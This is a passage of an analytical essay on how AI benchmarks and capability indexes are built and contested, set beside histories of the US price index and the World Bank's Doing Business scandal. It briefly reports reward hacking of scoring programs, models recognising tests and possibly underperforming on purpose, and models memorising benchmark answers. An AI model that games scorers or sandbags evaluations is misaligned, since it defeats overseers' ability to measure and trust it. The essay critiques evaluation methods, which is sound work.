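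METR then chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Staff try scaffolds on a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. In February 2026 METR tried Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products, and neither clearly beat its usual scaffolds. Each run has a limit on tokens and time, and METR checks afterwards that the limit wasn't too tight. It aims to measure what a model can do almost regardless of cost, which is reasonable for a safety evaluator but less useful to a customer with a budget.

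The model attempts each task six times and is scored on the fraction of attempts that succeed, so a task it solves three times counts as half solved. If one success in six were enough to pass, a model with a 20% chance on each attempt would pass 74% of the time. That rule would suit a mathematician who can check every proof by computer and keep the one that works, but it would badly mislead someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

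METR also has to decide how to score a run when the model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and change the scores where necessary.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics handled a similar problem differently in April 2020. Its interviewers had recorded many people on temporary layoff as employed but absent from work, although the rules classified them as unemployed. The Bureau left the answers unchanged, published an unemployment rate of 14.7%, and told readers that correct classification would have added almost 5 percentage points. METR's approach gives a truer headline figure, but depends on the reviewers' judgement. Publishing the figure with and without the reviewers' decisions would remove most of the reason to argue about them.

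### Wrong answers and refusals

A model can answer "I don't know" on a test of factual knowledge, but METR's tasks have no equivalent. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 35. If each wrong answer loses p points, A scores 60 − 40p and B scores 55 − 10p.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
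|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 |
| 1/10 | 56 | 54 |
| 1/6 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 1/4 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 |

B scores higher than A when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one sixth of a point. A and B could even be the same model, because if B guessed at the 35 questions it declined and got five right, its results would match A's exactly. A's whole lead on plain accuracy could therefore come from guesses that are right one time in seven. If the penalty is p points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough, and with a one-point penalty the chance must be above 50%.

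The College Board, which runs the American SAT exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, so that blind guessing gained nothing on average. It dropped the deduction in 2016. Most AI tests have never deducted points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, argues that this rewards models for attempting every question and gives laboratories a reason to train them to do so.

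Artificial Analysis' own test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions. The firm's *All evaluations* describes a net score from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, so each wrong answer in effect loses one point. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model does not know the answer. The denominator includes refusals but not right answers. Model A's rate is therefore 40 out of 40, or 100%, and model B's is 10 out of 45, or 22%.

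The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. Astra guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions that it fails to answer correctly, not 59% of all questions, and the ones it fails may be a small part of the test.

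A low rate doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the test in late 2025 despite a rate of 88%. It got just over half of the questions right, and its correct answers outnumbered its many wrong guesses.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* proposes penalizing confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, on the main scoreboards and not just on a few extra tests. OpenAI would currently lose under this rule, at least against Google, which makes the proposal easier to believe. The rule is right for questions of fact, but the case is weaker for programming, where Artificial Analysis itself says that attempts which might fail are useful because running the code exposes the failure. No single penalty suits every use, since one point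 is too little for a question about a drug dose and probably too much for a pub quiz.

### From 50% to 80%

A time horizon also depends on the success rate that the evaluator chooses. METR fits a curve for each AI model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so:

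80% horizon = 50% horizon × 4^(−1/b)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, so b is about 0.6.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also gives the original study's average slope as "roughly 0.6", but it uses base-2 logarithms, so the equivalent slope in the formula above is about 0.87. The table applies several slopes to a 12-hour horizon. The last two slopes are invented.

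| Slope b | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (Opus 4.6) | 10% | 1 h 11 min |
| 0.87 (original average) | 20% | 2 h 26 min |
| 1 | 25% | 3 h |
| 2 | 50% | 6 h |

The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of six hours and a slope of 1 would rank below Opus 4.6 at 50% but above it at 80%, where its horizon is an hour and a half. A company would naturally quote whichever figure put it ahead. METR publishes both, but not a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. Extrapolating the Opus 4.6 curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which suggests the curve is unreliable that far out.

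A model's chance of solving a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

This makes "80%" ambiguous, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes two readings. The first is how long a task of average difficulty can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. The second is how long tasks can be before the model's success rate drops below 80% on tasks of that length picked at random, including unusually hard ones. For the same model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's analysis put the horizon at 110 minutes on the first reading and 5 minutes on the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes, and a METR reply under the post says that its method is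 closer to the second reading.

### How far the modelling moves the figure

Alexander Barry of METR wrote the March 2026 analysis after METR found a mistake in its own statistics. A term in the calculation had slightly flattened every curve, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried other reasonable choices, most of which lowered these figures further.

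| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Mark every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |

The 15-minute change is the strangest because it improves the model's results but lowers its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallower to fit those failures. A shallower curve crosses 50% further to the right. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

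The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation problems whose solutions are public. Opus 4.6 solved most of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had solved a quarter or a half at best. This looks like evidence of training on the test, but METR thinks a few tasks carry a lot of weight. That seems the likelier explanation, since METR found no sign of memorised answers and Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation in general. However, it rests partly on Anthropic's statement to METR that it had not trained on the problems.

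The human times are rough too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR estimates the length of tasks that no person finished, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analyst who posts as ErnestScribbler (2026) allows for failed attempts, which raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

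The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. A regulator could therefore rely on METR's data for the speed of progress, but should be wary of writing "a time horizon above 24 hours" into a rule, because METR's confidence intervals for time horizons often extend a factor of two in each direction.

Successive doublings of an AI time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

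METR has interests of its own. Long horizons draw attention to the risks it works on, and it receives model access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it published an analysis that lowered its best-known numbers, and it made the code and raw data public. ErnestScribbler and Fithian used them to redo the work.

### Why measurement is getting harder

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which lasted more than 30 hours. In November it reported results on a harder set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour,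 which implies an average doubling time of about 4.2 months over the 20 months between, though the tasks changed during that period.

The authors also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and much of the difficulty comes from using human time as the measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so the time a task takes people is a weaker guide to how hard it is for models. Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

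METR responded by including tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These scores depend on the markers' judgement, which gives critics another choice to dispute, but leaving judgement out would bias the result more. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well.

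A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake. A model that knows it is taking a capability test could do badly on purpose, and a developer near a legal limit might not look very hard for signs of this.

The day after METR's November report, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exceed those seen at work. He compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use. At the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

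The gap Naam describes between benchmark and workplace time horizons is probably real but inflated. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from Epoch AI's capability index, not a METR measurement. Staff also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But METR had been saying for some time that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Benchmark and workplace horizons measure different things, and Naam is right that many forecasts treat them as the same.

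### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, let companies test unreleased models there under code names and publish only the scores they liked.

Singh, Nan and colleagues examined private testing of model variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using about two million votes on 243 models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants and publishing the best raised the top score by about 100 points. To see how much chance affects scores, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

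They also found that LMArena showed some companies' models far more often than others. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the voting data, while 83 open-weight models shared under a third. The data is valuable because companies can train on it. When the researchers trained a small model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate against a comparison model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

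Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which sells models that compete on the same leaderboard. LMArena replied that the simulation was unrealistic, that the study had undercounted open models, and that any company could submit as many variants as it liked. It said that showing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't try them.

Arithmetic can resolve part of the argument over the simulation. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, the top scorer would have been rated about 13 points too high by chance. A gain of 100 points requires variants that differ in quality, and a company that picks and releases a better variant deserves its score.

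In April 2025 an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for the Arena but did not release, reached second place. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd once LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its policy on what companies may submit. After the study it also promised a new method for choosing which models to show. It did not agree to publish the scores of withdrawn variants, so readers still couldn't tell whether a top score was a company's first attempt or its twenty-seventh. LMArena also gained from the rule it had set, because early models from famous companies attract visitors.

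### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. The same day Epoch AI revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work.

Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath until around the time of the o3 launch, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. After complaints on LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the lack of openness a mistake. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and all their solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would hold back. OpenAI had promised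 verbally not to train on them.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that promise, but access to the problems helps a developer considerably even if it never trains on them. The developer can read them to learn which skills to work on and when its model is ready for an announcement.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 and got about 10%. Part of the gap between this and OpenAI's higher score came from the model, since OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for everyday use. OpenAI had also allowed more compute, possibly used a stronger scaffold, and tested on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Because all of these differed at once, outsiders could not tell how much each one mattered. Both scores may well have been accurate, but only the lower one was for the released model.

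Holding back some solutions from OpenAI let people check later for an unfair advantage. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked and 5 of the 28 whose solutions it had. If cheating had raised the score, the model would have done better on the second group.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a revised version of the Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the two versions separately and labels the first one "old". A chart that combined scores from both versions would mix changes in the problems with changes in the models.

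### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 programmers to screen the tasks and published a cleaner set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. Major developers then quoted their models' scores on it.

The headline scores were not always comparable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9%, compared with the 74.5% Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI disclosed that it had left out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been 71.5%, so the 0.4-point lead did not establish that GPT-5 would have scored higher on the full test.

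In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the test and advised others to do the same. Its review covered the 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers checking each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. One test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

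The 59.4% fault rate comes from tasks chosen because a strong model had failed them, so it can't be applied to the other 362. Still, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, were faulty. A programmer who wrote correct fixes but couldn't guess hidden details might have scored no more than about 84%, when the best models were already near 81%. Scores above about 84% are as likely to reflect memorization as skill.

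OpenAI recommended replacing the test with a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. It had an incentive to drop the old test, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on it at the time. But OpenAI was criticising its own selection of tasks and admitting that its own models had seen the answers, and the engineers' findings are valid regardless of which model was ahead.

The tests were also too lenient. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the recent AI fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit could not have caught this because it looked at tasks that o3 had failed. Epoch AI still includes SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks behind its capability index, which depends on the weight of each benchmark as well as its quality.

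## Combining test scores into an index

An index is a weighted average, and someone has to choose which tests to include and how much weight to give each one. Suppose a testing firm has scored two models on coding and science.

| | Coding | Science | Index, coding 60% and science 40% | Index, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 50 | 74 | 70 |
| Model Y | 70 | 75 | 72 | 72.5 |

X leads under the first set of weights and Y under the second, so each developer can quote a correctly calculated index with its own model on top. The models tie when coding has about 56% of the weight. Adding tests has the same effect as changing weights. If the firm added a second science test, got the same science scores again and gave all three tests equal weight, Y would lead by ten points.

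Statisticians who compile price indexes have a better starting point, because they can survey household spending and weight each category by its share. They have still had long disputes over the result.

### The wartime cost of living

During the Second World War the US government used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' cost-of-living index, the ancestor of today's consumer price index, to limit pay rises. In July 1942 the National War Labor Board, which settled wage disputes, gave workers at the smaller steel companies a 15% rise, roughly matching the rise in the index since January 1941. The Board then made 15% the ceiling for everyone. The ceiling was still 15% in January 1944, when the index had risen by 23%, according to Darren Rippy's history of the index for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

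That month George Meany and R. J. Thomas, union leaders on a presidential committee on the cost of living, reported that living costs had actually risen by at least 43.5%. The committee's chairman, William Davis, asked the economists Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research, Simon Kuznets and Margaret Reid to judge the claim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1945) set out how many percentage points each side thought the index had missed, and why.

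| Reason | Meany and Thomas | Mitchell committee |
|---|---|---|
| Faster rises in foods and rents that the Bureau didn't price | 7.22 | 0.30 |
| Cheaper goods disappearing from shops | 3.62 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Fewer special sales | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| Shops underreporting their prices | 0.98 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Worse quality | 6.93 | 1.46 to 2.69 |
| Total | 20.10 | 2.50 to 4.02 |

The unions had the direction right in every row but were far off on the size. Quality was the hardest item to settle. When a box of corn flakes shrank from eight ounces to six at the same price, the Bureau's agents recorded a higher price per ounce, but they had no similar way to account for a shirt that wore out sooner. Mitchell's committee looked for goods that families had to buy more of because the quality was poor, and it called its own figure a guess.

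Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the unions wanted higher pay and Davis also chaired the War Labor Board, which enforced the ceiling. His panel wasn't fully independent, because Kuznets worked for the War Production Board and Reid for the Bureau of the Budget. But the panel's conclusion has some outside support. Goldberg and Moye's *Isador Lubin* (1985), a chapter of their history of the Bureau, reports that union price surveys in Detroit differed a lot from the official figures until the union repeated its survey with the Bureau's methods and found no significant gap.

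The accuracy of the index hardly mattered for pay, because even the official figure was about eight points above the 15% wage ceiling. Davis accepted the hidden increases, added half a point for small cities, and put the total rise in living costs by September 1944 at 29 to 30%. The government kept the 15% formula anyway. After the war it let wages reflect a 33% rise, which included five points on top of the official index for poor quality and missing goods. The Bureau explained the five points in its monthly release but never added them to the index. Mitchell's committee had recommended keeping them separate because it thought its estimating methods were unsuitable for an official series.

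The committee's one firm suggestion was a new name, because the index tracked prices and not everything families had to spend. Frances Perkins, the Secretary of Labor, refused. She wrote of the critics that "they object to its shape and size". Her successor approved the change within weeks of taking office in 1945.

### The Boskin commission

Fifty years later, critics complained that the index rose too fast. In January 1995 Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that it overstated inflation by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year and that a correction could save $150 billion over five years. In June the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford, to study the problem. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated the overstatement at 1.1 points a year, with a plausible range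 of 0.8 to 1.6.

| Source of the overstatement | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Substitution between categories, such as beef and chicken | 0.15 |
| Substitution within a category, such as two kinds of apple | 0.25 |
| Shoppers moving to discount stores | 0.10 |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.10 |

Because benefits and tax brackets followed the index, overstating inflation by 1.1 points would add $148 billion to the deficit in 2006 and $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates. Correcting the overstatement would slow the growth of pensions. With measured inflation of 3%, a pension of $1,000 a month would grow to $1,344 in ten years, but only to $1,207 if each annual rise were 1.1 points smaller.

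The commission explained substitution with an invented shopper who buys a pound of beef and a pound of chicken at $1 each. When beef rises to $1.60 and chicken falls to 80 cents, the shopper switches to 0.8 pounds of beef and two pounds of chicken. The old basket, which the official index used, now costs $2.40 instead of $2.00, a rise of 20%. The new basket costs $2.88, up 3% from $2.80 at the old prices. The 20% figure leaves out the switch, while the 3% figure overstates how much the switch saves. One standard compromise is to multiply the two ratios and take the square root, which gives about 11%.

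Similarly, when shoppers moved to a discount store, the Bureau assumed that the lower price reflected worse service and recorded no fall in prices. The index also missed price falls in new products because they were added late. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the index a decade or more after they reached the shops, when their prices had already dropped by 80% or more.

Quality adjustment separates price rises from improvements in the product. Suppose a $550 television with a better picture replaces a $500 one. If the improvement is worth $50, the quality-adjusted price hasn't changed, and if it is worth nothing, the price has risen 10%. The commission assessed 27 categories separately. It found no reason to assume a quality bias in eight, and assigned the rest figures as high as 3.0 points a year for medical care and 5.6 for appliances and electronics.

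This was the weakest part of the report. The commission had no research budget. Gordon (2006), one of its members, writes in the retrospective *The Boskin Commission Report* that it extended findings about computers and television sets to goods that nobody had studied, such as electronic toys. The Bureau replied that some of the estimates cited no studies, and that its own analysis of fresh produce and motor fuel found them too high. Its economists also complained that the commission had paid too little attention to goods that got worse and to the quality adjustments the Bureau already made. A critical article in The New York Review of Books noted that some economists thought the Bureau might be overadjusting by as much as the commission thought it was underadjusting. Jerry Hausman and William Nordhaus, by contrast, criticised the report for undervaluing new products.

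Gordon replies that assuming zero bias where research is missing is also a guess, and a poor one if every related product has improved. This is a good argument when the goal is the best estimate at a given moment. It is less convincing for an index that adjusts pensions every year, because different statisticians must be able to repeat the procedure and get the same result. The Bureau raised that objection in 1997, and Mitchell's committee had raised it about its own figures in 1944.

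Trimming the inflation index was just as hard politically. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress* reports that a proposal to cut the annual benefit increase by half a percentage point had won 46 votes in the Senate the year before. Senator Frank Lautenberg now wanted Congress to close tax loopholes and cut corporate subsidies first. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, campaigned against any trimming, and Congress never passed a general cut.

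In January 1999, though, the Bureau switched to geometric means in categories covering about 61% of spending, which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. In the beef example, a plain average of the two price changes gives a 20% rise, while a geometric mean gives 13%. For computers and televisions, the Bureau adopted hedonic regression, which uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. It began updating the weights every two years, after leaving them unchanged for eleven. In 2002 it launched a separate chained index that accounts fully for substitution between categories.

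Bureau economists had been studying most of these problems since the early 1990s, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. The Bureau's changes also produced much of the budget gain that Congress had declined to vote for. *How To Improve The Consumer Price Index*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for lower spending, projected that changes in method would lower measured inflation by 0.7 percentage points a year compared with the early 1990s. It estimated that this would improve the budget by about $97 billion by 2003.

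The people who wanted a lower index turned out to be right about substitution. Between 2000 and 2006 the main index rose 0.38 points a year faster than the chained one, more than twice the commission's estimate of 0.15 for substitution. Their case on quality was weaker. After studying dresses in decades of Sears catalogues, as well as rents, Gordon cut the commission's figure for quality and new products from 0.6 to about 0.4. His revised estimate of the total overstatement for 1995–96 was 1.2 to 1.3 points. According to a column in the Sun Journal, Brent Moulton, a former government statistician, later put the remaining overstatement at 0.85.

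Gordon also found that such a bias cannot have lasted for centuries. If the index had overstated inflation by 1.5 points a year since 1569, the median income that year would have been $5.60 in today's money, enough for less than an ounce of potatoes a day. But the townspeople painted by Pieter Brueghel, who died that year, were well fed.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is the best-known commercial AI index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the weight, and these weights are not based on a household survey.

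| Category | Tests and their share of the whole index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Giving each category a quarter of the weight is a judgement that science matters as much as coding. How a test's results are scaled also affects how much it counts, but this doesn't appear in the table of weights. AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, produces a rating like a chess player's, mostly from comparing two models' work at a time. To turn the rating into a percentage, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points on the test and 0.75 points on the index. If the firm divided by 1,500 instead, the same lead would add a full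 point to the index.

The firm also had to decide how to treat guessing. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 points for correct answers and 5 for a low hallucination rate. At the hallucination rates reported in autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon (4%) would earn 4.8 of those 5 points and GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) about 2. That difference of almost three points is large for this index, whose top three models scored 50, 49 and 48 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026.

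Changing the AI models that grade the answers can shift scores by a similar amount. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but one moved by 2.7 points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis runs every test itself on every model it ranks. Epoch AI wants to compare models released years apart, many of which have never been run on the same test. *Interpreting ECI*, a guide to its Epoch Capabilities Index, notes that most tests Epoch AI tracks stop being useful within one to three years. The index therefore links scores from different tests. Epoch AI's overview lists 41 tests, but its list of benchmarks has 59, presumably because it keeps adding them.

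The method resembles item response theory, which designers of school exams and psychological questionnaires use to place people on a scale that nobody can observe directly. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* gives stress and knowledge as examples of such scales. For AI, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer estimates all the Cs and Ds together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores.

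Three invented models and two tests are enough to show how this works. The steepness is 1 for both tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | Not taken |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | Not taken | 73% |

P's capability equals the difficulty of test 1. By the formula, Q's score of 88% on test 1 puts it two units above that test, and its score of 27% on test 2 puts it one unit below that one, so test 2 is three units harder than test 1. R is one unit above test 2 and therefore four units above P, although P and R have no test in common.

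The comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had trained it on the questions in test 2 and raised its score there to 50%, test 2 would look only two units harder than test 1, and R would fall to three units above P because of how a rival was trained. One contaminated score distorts the results much less when there are dozens of tests and many more models, but it matters more where few models connect the old tests to the new.

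Stitching has an advantage over a plain average when tests become too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the Epoch index to explain why a test best separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the formula above, a model four units above a test scores 98% and one five units above scores 99%, so the test barely separates them. Such a test has little influence on how the stitched index ranks strong models, but it keeps its full weight in a plain average, where it adds nearly the same points to every leading model until somebody removes it.

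The index still depends on which tests are included. "General capability" here means whatever those tests have in common, and if most of them involve mathematics and code, a model that is good at those will look generally capable. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and members of its safety team helped write it. The index also includes FrontierMath, much of which OpenAI owns. Both companies have a real interest in the results, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so a sceptic can remove FrontierMath and rerun the calculation.

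Anthropic's internal index, on which Kaplan compared GPT-4o with o3, is a version of this method. Outsiders can't rerun it without Anthropic's test results. A company could unintentionally bias such an index by writing tests for the skills it has been working on.

### Retired tests and new goods

Saturated tests resemble the old goods in a price basket. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* notes that AI companies had long quoted these tests in their marketing. The change improved the index, though it removed some flattering scores. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had nearly saturated, and gave more weight to private test sets to discourage gaming.

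Tests turn over much faster than the items in any price index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but the index no longer included it by version 5.0.1. Five of the nine tests in the June version, which together carried 54% of the weight, are gone, and the other four continue in newer editions.

When price statisticians change the basket of goods, they splice the new basket onto the old one so that the index doesn't jump. Artificial Analysis doesn't do this with its index. The Decoder reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. No model had become worse, but a rule or contract that referred to "a score above 60" would no longer have applied to any model.

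Splicing would fix the jump, and Epoch AI does something close to it, but splicing can't supply a common unit or a set of weights. A price index has both, because rent and beef are measured in dollars and household spending shows how much of each belongs in the basket. Ten points on a coding test and ten on a science test have no such relation. The scale is also a choice. Instead of percentages, the firm that tested X and Y could average log-odds, the logarithm of the right answers divided by the wrong ones, as in the stitching example. With equal weights, X would then lead by 1.10 to 0.97, although Y leads on percentages, and both calculations are correct.

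An index-maker could weight each test by what customers pay for that kind of work. The result would be a reasonable index of commercial usefulness but a bad one for a regulator. Hardly anybody pays for help with making a pathogen, so a model's ability to give that help would get almost no weight.

The comparison with a price index also fails because developers train models with tests in mind, while farmers don't grow apples with the price index in mind. Adding an item late is a defect in a price basket, but adding a test late can be an advantage because developers have had less time to practise on it.

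### Doing Business

Changes to the underlying data can alter a ranking even when the weights stay the same. The World Bank's Doing Business index scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company, and governments advertised their positions. In June 2020, people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data. The Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) disclosed them that August, and in January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021) made the findings public in September.

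China was heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition. The investigators found that staff first considered changing what the index covered, such as by adding Hong Kong's data to China's. When that failed, they changed China's data for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, a summary of press reports. China ranked 78th. At the time, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. The Daily Monitor's *Ex-World Bank bosses cited in faking Doing Business reports* says the investigators also found altered data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

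WilmerHale concluded that pressure over China had come from the office of Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. CFO reports that Georgieva thanked the director of the research department for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the negotiations.

Georgieva, who by 2021 was running the International Monetary Fund, said that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, defended her in *A Coup Attempt at the IMF* (2021). He wrote that the director himself denied being pressured to change the data, and that staff had rechecked the numbers and made tiny corrections. The IMF's board decided in October 2021 that the evidence didn't conclusively show an improper role, and kept her in the job. Her part in the affair is still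 in dispute. The Bank had discontinued Doing Business on the day it released the investigation.

If the corrections to China's data really were tiny, the case against the ranking is stronger, because they moved the country seven places. Countries in the middle of the table had such close scores that a small revision could move one past several others. Publishing the formula would not have exposed the changes, because staff had altered the data that went into it, and anyone who reran it would have got China's 78th place again.

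## Collecting the figures and checking them

The World Bank's staff could move China up the ranking because they controlled the data that went into the formula. Most statistics share this weakness, since a statistical office measures very little itself. It relies on shops to report their prices, employers to report how many people they pay, and ministries to report what they spent.

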